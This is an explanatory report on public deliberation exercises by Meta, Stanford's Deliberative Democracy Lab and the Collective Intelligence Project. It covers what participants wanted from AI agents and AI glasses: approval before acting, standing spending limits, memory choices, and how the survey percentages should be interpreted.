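# What Deliberating Publics Wanted from AI Agents Acting on Users' Behalf

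## How the public was asked about AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that answers questions and also carries out actions for a user, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or sending a message. Delegation means letting an agent act or decide in the user's place. Between October 2023 and November 2025, about 4,500 members of the public took part in five consultations on how agents, and the chatbots that came before them, should behave. Meta, the company behind Facebook and WhatsApp, sponsored three. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened another with Meta and five other technology companies, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, ran the remaining one.

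The organisers' definitions of an agent agree on the essentials. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), on the October 2024 forum, describes agents as AI that responds to written or spoken prompts by performing actions on the user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI*, an article about the November 2025 forum, adds that agents reason and plan. Planning makes delegation difficult because an agent that compares three hotels and reserves one has made a choice that a chatbot recommending all three would leave to the user.

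Suppose someone tells an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for under $500. The agent can search for fares without asking, since searching doesn't commit the user to anything. It then finds two flights that fit the instruction, a cheap nonrefundable one that leaves at six in the morning and a more expensive one that the user can change later. The agent could pick one and pay, or it could ask the user and risk the cheap seat selling before they reply. The hotel's website then adds fees that bring the total to $530 and requires a scan of the user's passport. The agent has to go over budget, ask again, or stop and hand back a half-finished booking.

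The original instruction doesn't cover any of this. Somebody has to decide in advance how the agent will behave at each point, and at present that is mostly the company that builds it. Even for a message to the hotel about a late arrival, somebody has to decide whether the agent writes openly as software or in the traveller's name. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* warns that the line between "acting for you" and "acting as you" will blur.

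### How a Deliberative Poll works

Four of the five consultations used Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. An ordinary poll records what people think now, often about something they have barely considered. A Deliberative Poll tries to estimate what the same public would think after learning about the subject and hearing the arguments under good conditions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) counts more than 50 in-person polls by Fishkin's centre between 1990 and 2017, typically with 200 to 300 people who travelled to one place for several days. The AI forums took place online, on a video platform that Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong helped to build.

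*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of recruitment, for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. YouGov, a polling company with large online panels that people choose to join, interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in a control group that would only answer the surveys. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) deliberated, fewer than one in ten of everyone YouGov had interviewed. In the control group, 1,108 people finished the second survey.

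YouGov then weighted the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matched the population on age, gender and education. Meta says it generally works with Stanford and polling firms to find a representative sample for its forums in each country, and helps participants who need devices, internet access or childcare.

Participants complete the first survey before any discussion. They rate one-sentence proposals about what a product should do or who should decide, and answer factual questions that measure their knowledge of AI.

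Participants then receive briefing material, in text and video, that explains the technology and gives arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee checks it for balance. For the industry-wide forum of November 2025, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American non-profit) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also sat on the expert panels. In Meta's forum on AI glasses, held the same month, participants could question a chatbot that was given only the briefing material. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that 56.5% of the American participants used it.

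The core of the event is the small-group discussions, held in video rooms with no human moderator and ideally 8 to 15 people each. Microphones stay off until someone clicks a button to speak. The speaker then has 45 seconds while others wait in a queue that everyone can see, and anyone with an urgent point can break in for 15 seconds. If the room is silent for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone to speak. It also prompts any individual who has said nothing for a set time, usually three minutes. Some of these prompts include the briefing argument the group has discussed least.

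The arguments for and against each proposal stay on the screen while the group discusses it. The group moves to the next proposal when more than half of those who respond to a quick private poll want to, or when the discussion has run 20% over its allotted time. The software scores the live transcript for abusive language, and staff watching the rooms decide whether to step in. The software does not correct false statements, summarise the discussion or prompt the group to agree on anything.

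Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that tested whether people deliberate as well without a human moderator. Researchers randomly assigned participants to an in-person group with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. A second experiment, in Nepal, mostly supported this result under poorer technical conditions.

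In the last 15 minutes of a small-group session, each participant can propose a question for the experts. The group ranks the proposals, edits the best ones and chooses two. Software can then cluster the questions from all the rooms into a shorter list within minutes. The experts, picked to represent competing views, answer in a plenary session. According to Meta, they are also responsible for correcting misinformation that came up in the rooms. This partly makes up for the platform not commenting on matters of fact. Small groups and plenaries alternate until the agenda is finished.

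This process takes less time than the in-person version did. According to the platform's records, each participant was scheduled for three hours of small-group time in the 2024 forum, two and a half in the industry-wide forum and five in the glasses forum. People assigned to a room actually spent an average of about 2.0, 1.7 and 1.7 hours in one, respectively, including those who left early.

Finally, both participants and the control group rate the same proposals again. Opinions could change between the two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a news story about an agent that emptied someone's bank account, but such a story would reach both groups. If participants' average rating of a proposal rose by 0.8 points and the controls' rose by 0.3, only 0.5 points of the increase could be attributed to the event. The comparison works best when the two groups start out alike, so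 it helps to draw both from people who had said they wanted to take part. In the American glasses forum, for instance, the average age was 48.5 among participants and 48.7 among controls.

### From ratings to percentages

For most proposals, the reports give the average rating and the shares of people who support the proposal, oppose it, place themselves in the middle or answer "don't know". The averages imply a scale from 0 to 10. In the American glasses report, the most popular proposal averaged 8.6, and people who had not finished high school gave one proposal an average of 0.84, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The midpoint would be 5, so higher ratings presumably count as support and lower ones as opposition.

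Reporting ratings as the percentage of people in support hides how strongly they feel, because a 6 and a 10 both count as support. If a group's ratings rose from 7 to 9, that percentage would stay the same. An average would show the change, but it can hide division, since an average of 5 can come from a lukewarm public or one split between zeros and tens.

The percentages in the reports are calculated with "don't know" answers included in the total. These answers usually become less common after deliberation, so support and opposition can both rise without anybody changing sides. This mattered considerably in the German result on one proposal from the 2023 chatbot forum, that chatbots built for amusement should favour edgy, unpredictable replies.

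| German participants, 2023 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 42.3% | 47.7% |
| In the middle | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| Disagree | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Don't know | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| Agree, leaving out "don't know" | 52.4% | 50.4% |

Published support rose by more than five points, but support among people who gave a rating fell by two. The average rating rose only slightly, from 5.64 to 5.89, and Chang and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant. A rise in support therefore needs to be checked against the average and the drop in "don't know" answers before it is treated as evidence of persuasion. Percentages from the second survey are less affected by "don't know" answers because few people are still undecided by then.

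### The five consultations

The 2023 forum dealt with chatbots, which answer but do not act. It is included here because Meta and Stanford built the 2024 forum on it, and because some of its questions, such as how much a system should remember about its user, came up again when the subject was agents. The organisers wrote nineteen proposals for 2024, half as many as the year before. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a short summary from the lab's parent centre, says participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, separately by country. Each country also had its own independent sample, so the 2024 forum was five parallel polls, averaging fewer than 180 people each.

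The industry-wide forum began with the software company Oracle, the payments company PayPal, Meta and Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined before it took place. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's public announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says the forum would help companies anticipate what users want from agents and build trust with users. Companies with products to sell thus backed all four Deliberative Polls, which affects how much weight to give the findings.

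| Consultation | Date | Countries | Sample | Organiser | Sponsor or partners | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot forum | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545, plus 1,108 controls | Meta with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | Meta | What principles should guide generative AI's dealings with users? (38 proposals) |
| 2024 forum | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887, plus 1,033 controls | Meta with Stanford | Meta | How should agents offer proactive, personalised help? How should agents and users interact? (19 proposals) |
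| Industry-wide forum | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Stanford | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal; Collective Intelligence Project as adviser | How should people use agents? Where do users see most value in them? |
| Wearables forum | November 2025 | India, United States | 550, of whom 319 in the United States | Meta with Stanford | Meta | What should AI glasses record, and who should decide how people use them? |
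| Global Dialogues, sixth round | 2025, ahead of the industry-wide forum | About 60 | 1,037 | Collective Intelligence Project | Remesh and Prolific; developed with the industry-wide forum | How far do people trust agents to act for them, and what would they trade for convenience? |

The platform's records show higher numbers than the reports for the same events: 1,602 people in 2023, 911 in 2024, 535 in the industry-wide forum and 600 in the wearables forum. The records include everyone assigned to at least one room, while the reports include only those who completed both surveys. Stanford has announced a second industry-wide forum, with more companies, for 2026.

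### How the Global Dialogues differ

The Collective Intelligence Project holds a Global Dialogue about every two months, each with roughly a thousand people. The project repeats some questions in every round to follow trends, and partner organisations contribute others. The sixth round dealt with agents. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives bookings, money transfers and negotiations as examples of what people might delegate, and says the findings fed into the industry-wide forum.

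Participants come from Prolific, a company that supplies people for online research. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's own website, describes the recruitment. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of the sample equal to its share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, supplies 8.5% of participants. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country where it has many registered participants, but where it has few, it accepts whoever responds first from anywhere in the region. Staff monitor the quotas and re-advertise places or message people directly when a region falls behind.

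The participants resembled the world's population much more closely on some measures than on others. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores samples from 0 to 1 by how closely they match that population. The sixth round scored 0.995 for gender and 0.587 for the mix of countries.

A session lasts about 30 minutes and runs in seven languages on Remesh, a text-based platform for large groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on a peacebuilding project that used the same platform, describes how each turn works. Participants receive a message to read, a standard survey question or an open question. To answer an open question, they type a response and then vote on other people's answers, either by agreeing or disagreeing with one or by choosing between two. Each person then sees what fraction of the group agrees with their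 answer, along with a selection of other responses.

Participants cannot read a thousand answers in a few minutes. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that most of them never vote on most answers, and that a statistical model built on a language model fills in the missing votes. Agreement with a typed answer is therefore partly an estimate, while results from the standard survey questions are counts.

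The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes its dialogues as "seven rounds of deliberation". *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) presents such dialogues as a way to make deliberation workable with very large groups. The term is partly justified, because participants see other people's reasons, including those of people in other countries, in their own words, which a questionnaire would not show them.

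But the Global Dialogues lack most of what sets a Deliberative Poll apart. Participants may see a few lines of background on the screen, but they do not work through a vetted case for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals aloud, or question experts. Without a second survey or a control group, no one can tell whether reading the other answers changed anyone's mind. Hadfield, who works at the Collective Intelligence Project, and Konya call the Global Dialogues a survey. So did the Collective Intelligence Project when a reader asked about the sixth round's methods, replying, "We surveyed 1000 participants from around 70 countries". Hadfield and Konya put the number of countries nearer 60.

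The sixth round is thus best read as a wide survey of first reactions. Its percentages are most fairly compared with those from the survey that Deliberative Poll participants complete before reading or discussing anything.

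## The case for agents that ask before they act

About eight in ten participants in the sixth Global Dialogues round preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even when asking slows them down. High-stakes actions are those whose failure would be damaging or hard to undo. The Collective Intelligence Project's examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics.

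This answer is more informative than a simple vote for control because it involved a loss of speed, and almost anyone will accept more control if they give up nothing for it. But slowness is a mild drawback, and people might answer differently if the agent interrupted them twenty times a day, or if a cheap flight sold out while it waited for a reply. The project's summary of its early findings rounds the figure and paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether the three examples drew equal support. A mistaken bank transfer is a different kind of problem from a muddled school pickup. In August 2025, when the round took place according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, hardly any respondents were letting AI handle their finances, so most were judging something they had never tried.

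Participants in the industry-wide forum held a similar view after deliberating. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found them open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists "requiring final approval" among the safeguards that made people more open to agent autonomy. Neither account gives a percentage for this, so the forum gives little evidence of how many people insist on approval.

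Because the Collective Intelligence Project had a hand in both exercises, their agreement counts for somewhat less than agreement between two unconnected teams would.

Final approval is a narrower demand than approval at every step. An agent booking the weekend in Lisbon could compare fares, pick the flight the user can change later, fill in the passenger's details and stop at the payment page. The user would then see the actual price and cancellation terms, which nobody could have known when they gave the instruction. They would make one decision, at the last point where they could refuse without losing money.

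People outside the forums have described a similar arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the task while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final say. These respondents had not deliberated and were not a cross-section of the public, but they reached this view without seeing any forum's briefing material.

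### Why people want to be asked

The most practical reason to ask first is that some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose an agent picks the wrong flight once in every fifty bookings, and each wrong ticket costs $400 with no refund. Acting without asking then costs the user an average of $8 per booking, while a confirmation takes perhaps ten seconds. If the same agent misfiles one email in fifty, the user loses a minute searching for it, and confirming every email would take more time than the mistakes waste. Asking is therefore worthwhile when errors do serious harm, which would explain why participants singled out money and health.

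An agent's average performance can understate the case for asking first, because hundreds of correctly completed tasks are little comfort to a person who loses their rent money or takes the wrong dose of a medicine. Asking helps only if the user reads the question carefully enough to catch the error, and people who face constant prompts may stop reading carefully. Respondents in the sixth Global Dialogues round wanted agents to explain their reasoning and make mistakes easy to undo, as well as ask for consent.

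Other reasons for agents to ask first would apply even if agents never made mistakes. In the forum on AI glasses, one American wanted "full control and independence over how I use the glasses", and an Indian participant said "we should control the glasses, not the [other way around]" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Some participants worried that glasses acting on their own would weaken people's critical thinking. Similarly, survey respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Someone who enjoys planning a trip loses something when an agent plans it, even if the agent plans it well.

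Participants in the industry-wide forum wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture, but Meta found that they similarly preferred the agent to learn about it from the user directly rather than infer it from location or language. For example, an agent following this preference would ask which holidays a user keeps instead of guessing from their phone's language setting, even though the guess might well be right.

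Participants in the 2024 forum viewed agents positively, but Stanford CDDRL reports that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously when this was not transparent to them. They liked agents to ask clarifying questions before answering. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that across topics they consistently favoured options with transparency and user control.

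However, an agent can be transparent without asking for approval. If it buys a ticket and immediately sends a receipt, it has hidden nothing, but the user learns of the purchase too late to refuse it. The 2024 forum's discomfort with unseen action is therefore better evidence that agents should show users what they do than that they should wait for approval. Participants came closer to demanding approval when they considered how agents should remember past behaviour and preferences. They preferred making active choices to having memory on by default or being asked only once.

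Asking first can also protect privacy by preventing unwanted recordings that might later be leaked. Participants in the glasses forum feared that glasses recording on their own would capture sensitive information, which someone would then leak or misuse. They also worried about the people being filmed. One said that constant recording "disrespect[s] other people that may not want to be captured". The Stanford lab's American and Indian reports both print this remark, so it could have come from either country.

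### Three ways for AI glasses to record

The glasses forum came closest to testing asking for approval against the alternatives. Participants rated three proposals about when AI glasses should capture what is around the wearer. In one, the glasses would process their surroundings all the time and decide when to capture something. In another, the glasses would work out what to capture but "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first". In the third, the wearer would control when the AI processes the surroundings, and the glasses would capture only on a specific instruction.

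The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the following results for the 319 American participants, except the last two rows, which are recalculated from its percentages. A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large appearing by chance if average opinion had stayed the same. Researchers usually call a change statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| American participants | Glasses decide alone | Glasses ask first | Wearer gives the order |
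|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 3.115 | 5.565 | 7.949 |
| Average rating after | 2.352 | 5.606 | 8.593 |
| p-value of the change | below 0.001 | 0.865 | below 0.001 |
| Support before | 18.2% | 41.3% | 72.5% |
| Support after | 16.0% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| Don't know before | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.0% |
| Don't know after | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Support before, leaving out "don't know" | 21.0% | 48.5% | 80.6% |
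| Support after, leaving out "don't know" | 16.6% | 48.1% | 87.2% |

There is no reason to think that deliberation made Americans as a group any keener on glasses that ask. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% of all participants, but more people gave a rating after deliberation (95.6%) than before (85.1%), when 14.9% answered "don't know". Among those who gave a rating, support was 48.5% before and 48.1% after. Opposition likewise rose from 29.4% to 32.9% of all participants but stayed at about 34% of those who gave a rating. The average rating also barely moved (p = 0.865). Some individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

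Support for glasses that decide alone fell by only 2.2 points in the published figures, but the same calculation, which counts only people who gave a rating, shows support falling from 21.0% to 16.6% and opposition rising from 63.1% to 75.7%. Fewer than one in five Americans wanted the AI assistant to decide how people may use the glasses, whether in public, in private, or at work or school.

Support for capture on the wearer's order rose by 13 points in the published figures but by 6.6 points among people who gave a rating, so about half of the published rise reflects a fall in "don't know" answers. The rest looks like a real shift, since the average rating rose by a statistically significant 0.645 points. It is less certain how much of that shift the forum caused, because the figures track participants alone and the Stanford lab compared them with the control group only on answers given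 before the event. The final percentages do not depend on that comparison.

### Being asked and giving the order

After deliberation, 85.5% of American participants supported glasses that act when the wearer tells them to, and 46.0% supported glasses that ask the wearer before acting, although the wearer makes the final decision in both cases. Participants rated each proposal separately, and at least 31.5% must have supported both. Many others supported the first but not the second.

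Requiring approval protects people from actions they would have refused, but the device still selects what to ask about and when. If glasses ask before recording, the wearer can only accept or refuse. If they never ask about a child's first steps, the wearer may not think of recording them until the moment has passed. If the glasses instead act only on the wearer's orders, nothing happens until the wearer wants it to.

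The summary of Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) doesn't distinguish permission prompts from other controls. It reports the highest support for "users having controls available to them" over processing and capture. A product team reading that might conclude that Americans would be happy with glasses that ask permission, but fewer than half of them backed that design.

The proposals also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell why the one in which the glasses ask first did so much worse than capture on command. The wording about interrupting "my experience" reminded people that questions are annoying. Glasses that work out what to capture must also be observing before they ask, whereas capture on command let the wearer control the observing too. Americans may have disliked the interruptions, the constant observation or the loss of initiative, but the forum did not ask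 about each separately.

The explanation also has to fit India, where the gap was small. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that 76.1% of participants there supported glasses that ask and 81.2% supported capture on the wearer's order, with average ratings of 7.4 and 8.0. Indian support for glasses that decide alone fell from 52.5% to 39.4%. (The lab's text gives the second figure as 29.4%, but the percentages in its table add up to 100 with 39.4%.) So most Indian participants accepted a permission prompt as a form of control, while Americans were doubtful about it.

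Within the United States, the Stanford lab found no statistically significant differences by age or gender in how people rated the proposals. Before deliberation, however, ratings of the proposal for glasses that ask differed by where participants lived, averaging 6.38 among urban participants, 5.39 among suburban participants and 4.38 among rural participants. These differences were no longer statistically significant after deliberation.

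### Ten years from now

Participants rated the same three proposals again while imagining a time ten years ahead, when people commonly wear AI glasses. After deliberation, 82.6% of American participants supported capture on the wearer's order, 40.5% supported glasses that ask, and 16.2% supported glasses that decide alone. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found no significant difference between these answers and those about the present.

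| American participants, ten years ahead | Glasses decide alone | Glasses ask first | Wearer gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 3.036 | 5.599 | 8.003 |
| Average rating after | 2.427 | 5.173 | 8.502 |
| p-value of the change | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Support before, leaving out "don't know" | 24.5% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Support after, leaving out "don't know" | 16.9% | 43.0% | 84.4% |

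The result for glasses that ask permission is the least certain. Among people who gave a rating, support fell by ten points over the event, while support for present-day glasses stayed level. But the average rating fell by only 0.426 points, and the p-value of 0.080 is above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Americans may have liked permission prompts less once they imagined living with them, or the fall may be due to chance.

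Support for glasses that decide alone was almost the same in the future version (16.2%) as in the present one (16.0%), although many participants expected the technology to handle autonomous operation better in ten years. This suggests that today's clumsy technology was not the main objection, but the question specified only that the glasses would be common, not how reliable they would be. Some participants supported autonomous operation on the condition that wearers could limit it, and one predicted "settings just like there are with our computer and our phone". Worries about filming people without their consent and about data security also continued, and a more capable device would not necessarily remove either.

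### From glasses to errands

The glasses results are the most detailed evidence on approval in any of the forums, but recording people is an unusual task for an agent because it affects bystanders, and the wearer can't consent for them. Americans took this into account when they considered who should decide how people use the glasses. In private settings, 83.5% favoured leaving the decision to users, compared with 67.9% in public and 49.4% at work or school. Many participants said that people in shared spaces should get consent from others before recording. An agent that buys its user a plane ticket mostly puts the user's own money at risk, so the user's approval is much closer to being enough. But an agent also affects other people when it passes on a friend's phone number or writes to a colleague.

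Errands also differ in that the user starts them. A traveller tells the agent to book a weekend in Lisbon, and the agent asks for approval partway through the job. None of the three glasses proposals combined an order from the user with a question from the agent, so the 46.0% is not evidence that half of Americans would object to confirming a payment.

Glasses that ask are more like a proactive agent, which offers or begins help without being asked. It might notice that the user's passport is about to expire and ask whether to book a renewal appointment. The American results suggest that such an agent's offers, or the monitoring behind them, can annoy users even if it does nothing without permission. Opinion elsewhere was less negative. In the 2024 forum, Stanford CDDRL found that support for the claim that agents are intrusive when they are more proactive fell after deliberation.

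Many participants were also judging a product they knew only from description. Most of the Americans (57.9%) spent no time on AI tools for work or school on a typical day, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concluded that firsthand experience would help people understand what AI wearables can do. A booking is easier to imagine because most people have paid for something online and seen a confirmation page.

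The exceptions that participants made for glasses may apply to AI agents better than the percentages do. Participants were willing to let the glasses act alone for personal safety, for example to "turn itself on in an emergency situation to record things". They also made an exception for disabled people, for whom the glasses might read text aloud or help with poor hearing. A person under attack cannot stop to answer a prompt, and someone who relies on the glasses to read street signs would have to approve every sign. Approval before action works when the user can answer and the action can wait. If a thief is emptying a bank account while the account holder sleeps, an agent that can freeze the account does little good by waiting for approval.

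## The case for agents that act within limits the user has set

A sleeping account holder can't answer a prompt, but they could have told the agent beforehand to freeze the account if anyone tries to move more than $1,000 overnight. With a standing limit like this, the user decides in advance what the agent may do, and the agent acts within those bounds without asking again. For the weekend in Lisbon, the traveller might allow a total of up to $550, require a ticket they can change later and forbid the agent to share their passport. The agent could then accept the fees that bring the price to $530 but would have to stop when the hotel's website asks for the passport scan.

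A spending limit caps the total cost of an agent's mistakes, whereas approving each action gives the user a chance to catch mistakes only if they are paying attention. An agent limited to $200 a month can waste at most that much, however many bad purchases it makes. The agent must be unable to exceed the limit, as with a prepaid card. The limit also only protects against financial losses, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a rude email to the user's landlord.

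### What users would gain

The most obvious benefit is that these agents save time, mostly by reducing waits for approval. An agent that needs three approvals during an errand can only work while its user is available, so a ten-minute job can take all afternoon if the user is in meetings. An agent with a budget and a few rules could finish the job overnight.

In a panel discussion recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Agents Ensuring Responsible Deployment* (2025), one speaker hoped that agents would take over much of the "mental load" of daily life. Examples included managing children's pick-ups from after-school activities, planning meals around a family's preferences and finding a car that holds three child seats but fits a cramped parking space. Much of this load is remembering what needs doing and when, so an agent that keeps asking the user questions leaves them with some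 of that work. Even so, the speaker imagined the agent paying bills only "with your permission", and expected the technology to take years.

Limits may also lead to better decisions. Someone who sets a monthly budget in advance has time to think about what they can afford. If they instead approve purchases one at a time, each small amount looks reasonable, and they may never add them up.

Setting a limit doesn't have to mean giving up control. A user who tells an agent not to ask about purchases under $20 has made a decision, and an agent that asks anyway is ignoring it. The glasses that Americans liked best also left decisions to the user, since they did nothing until the wearer gave an order. But a standing order covers situations the user hasn't seen yet, and the glasses forum did not ask about standing orders.

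People may also set their limits badly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants trained an imaginary personal assistant and decided what data it could share about their health, finances and entertainment. They often gave it too much permission or too little. An agent with too little permission keeps stopping to ask, while one with too much can expose data without a prompt that would alert the user. The participants' choices also depended on the kind of data and the context in which the assistant would share it, which is difficult to capture in one general rule. Users would therefore probably need to correct their limits after seeing the agent at work.

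### Low-risk tasks first

Meta reports that participants in the industry-wide forum supported agents for repetitive tasks and for low-risk ones. Some tasks, such as reordering printer paper, are both. Paying the rent is repetitive, but a missed payment could be serious. Booking a restaurant in an unfamiliar city is low-risk but different every time.

Limits are easier to write for repeated tasks because the user knows what a normal result looks like. For example, they could let the agent pay the electricity bill whenever it is within 20% of last month's. A decision about a new medicine has no such history. Meta's summary does not report how participants judged tasks that are both repetitive and risky, such as paying the rent.

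Participants' openness to riskier tasks depended on safeguards, and the only specific one that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta mention is approval before the final step. The finding is good evidence that people would let an agent do more of a risky task, but weaker evidence that they would let it finish one alone within a budget. Participants might have accepted a spending cap as a safeguard, but none appears in the published findings.

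*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found a similar ordering among its American respondents, who were more willing to automate communication and travel than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. Privacy concerns varied considerably between areas of life but did not predict how much automation people wanted once the analysis accounted for other factors.

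These are correlations, so they don't show that trying an agent makes people more willing to delegate. People who already liked the idea may have tried it sooner. If experience does increase willingness, though, people should consider more tasks safe to hand over as they use agents more.

People's enthusiasm for using AI for communication tasks may not extend to the rest of their social lives. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that before one Indian forum, people were very excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Someone can be happy to have an agent draft a note to their landlord without wanting one involved in their friendships.

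The American glasses forum also asked about sharing data in return for useful services, which an agent would need before it could do much. After deliberation, average willingness to share preferences for recommendations such as vacation plans was 5.75 among urban participants, 5.74 among suburban ones and 4.07 among rural ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that all three groups were less willing to share financial data for help with investments or a tax return, with averages of 4.47, 4.64 and 3.13. Even for vacation recommendations, the averages were close to the midpoint of the scale or below it.

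### Emergencies and disability

Users could set standing limits that cover the exceptions glasses participants made for emergencies and disability, such as "record if someone attacks me" or "read every sign aloud". According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, many Indian participants thought the AI assistant could use mapping technology to work out whether recording was allowed in a place such as a government building. They also wanted, in addition to government rules, a built-in mode that would start recording in an emergency.

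In these examples, people make the rule and the device applies it. Participants were less enthusiastic about letting the assistant make the rules. Among Indian participants, support for letting the assistant decide how people use AI glasses in public fell from 62.4% to 50.0% over the event, and the average rating fell from 6.2 to 5.1.

If the wearer allows glasses to record only in an emergency, such as an attack, the glasses have to detect when one is happening. This is harder than checking whether a price is below $550. The glasses might mistake a loud film for a fight or miss a quiet threat.

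The exception for disabled wearers doesn't require the glasses to keep recordings. Glasses that read signs to a blind person must process images continuously, but they could delete each image after reading it. The proposal that participants rated combined continuous processing with letting the glasses decide what to capture. Its low American rating is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would view glasses that process images continuously without saving them.

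Participants raised these exceptions in discussion and did not rate them separately, so there is no percentage for how many agreed.

### What an agent should remember

Agents that follow standing limits need to remember them, along with other facts about the user. The 2024 forum considered several ways to decide what an agent may remember. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy while asking for a recipe. If memory is on by default, the agent stores the allergy unless the user has turned memory off. If the agent asks only once, a "yes" during set-up covers the allergy and everything the user mentions later. If users choose actively, they continue to decide what the agent may remember.

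Participants preferred active choice, but the text of Stanford CDDRL's summary doesn't report percentages by country, which of the other two options came second, or whether all five countries agreed.

This result complicates the case for limits set once in advance. Participants preferred staying involved to being asked only once, the option closest to a rule that the user sets and never revisits. They also liked reminders that agents can personalise their experience. Such reminders would let people reconsider an old setting without approving every use of it. A standing limit would fit these preferences better if users could easily see and change it, and if the agent occasionally reminded them of it.

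Participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations, but the organisers describe the conditions slightly differently. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says participants supported this "as long as" transparency and user controls were in place, while the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says "especially if". Meta's wording makes transparency and user controls a requirement, but Stanford's implies that some participants would have supported memory without them.

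Tech Policy Press illustrates what can go wrong when an agent remembers too little. A user tells an agent to forget their peanut allergy, forgets doing so, and months later asks it to order lunch. The agent orders a spring roll with peanut sauce, and the user ends up in hospital. Active choice works badly here because the user has to predict which facts will matter later. An agent could reduce the danger by warning the user before deleting an allergy, or by asking about allergies whenever it orders food.

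*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues more broadly that people strongly favour systems that remember their preferences, and that abstract privacy concerns rarely stop them from adopting convenient tools. That may be true, but people who adopt a chatbot accept its memory along with everything else it does, so their adoption doesn't show that they would have chosen memory by default if the company had offered them all three options. The forum asked people directly which option they preferred, though they didn't have to live with the consequences.

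Companies have meanwhile expanded what their AI systems remember. ITIF notes that in 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations, and that in 2026 Google introduced memory tools. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which the system had created 96% of stored memories on its own, and 4% came from a user's explicit instruction. Some of those users may have been content with what the system chose, but this practice is far from the active choice that participants in the 2024 forum preferred.

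### Clarifying questions and initiative

Participants in the 2024 forum liked clarifying questions, which can give an agent more guidance than approval prompts do. An agent that asks at the start whether a low price matters more than a changeable ticket can use the answer to choose among dozens of flights, whereas from an approval prompt at the end it learns only whether the user accepts the flight it chose. A good clarifying question can lead the user to set a limit they hadn't thought of, and save several interruptions later.

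*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents which rely on such questions assume an expert user who already knows what they want. It argues that this is unrealistic and that agents should help people construct their preferences. Someone who has never been to Lisbon may not know which neighbourhood they would like. An agent could show them a quiet hotel on a hill and a noisier one near the restaurants, and explain what each would mean for their weekend. This would probably help, but it would also give the agent more influence, because the user's preferences would depend partly on which hotels it picked.

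The same objection applies to standing limits. If an agent asks a first-time visitor to a city for a maximum hotel price, the visitor may name one that is too low for any decent hotel. The agent would then follow the instruction exactly and produce a bad result.

Stanford CDDRL found that, after deliberating, participants also agreed less with the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive. They agreed more with the claims that agents' efficiency is saving many companies time and resources and that agents help people become more creative.

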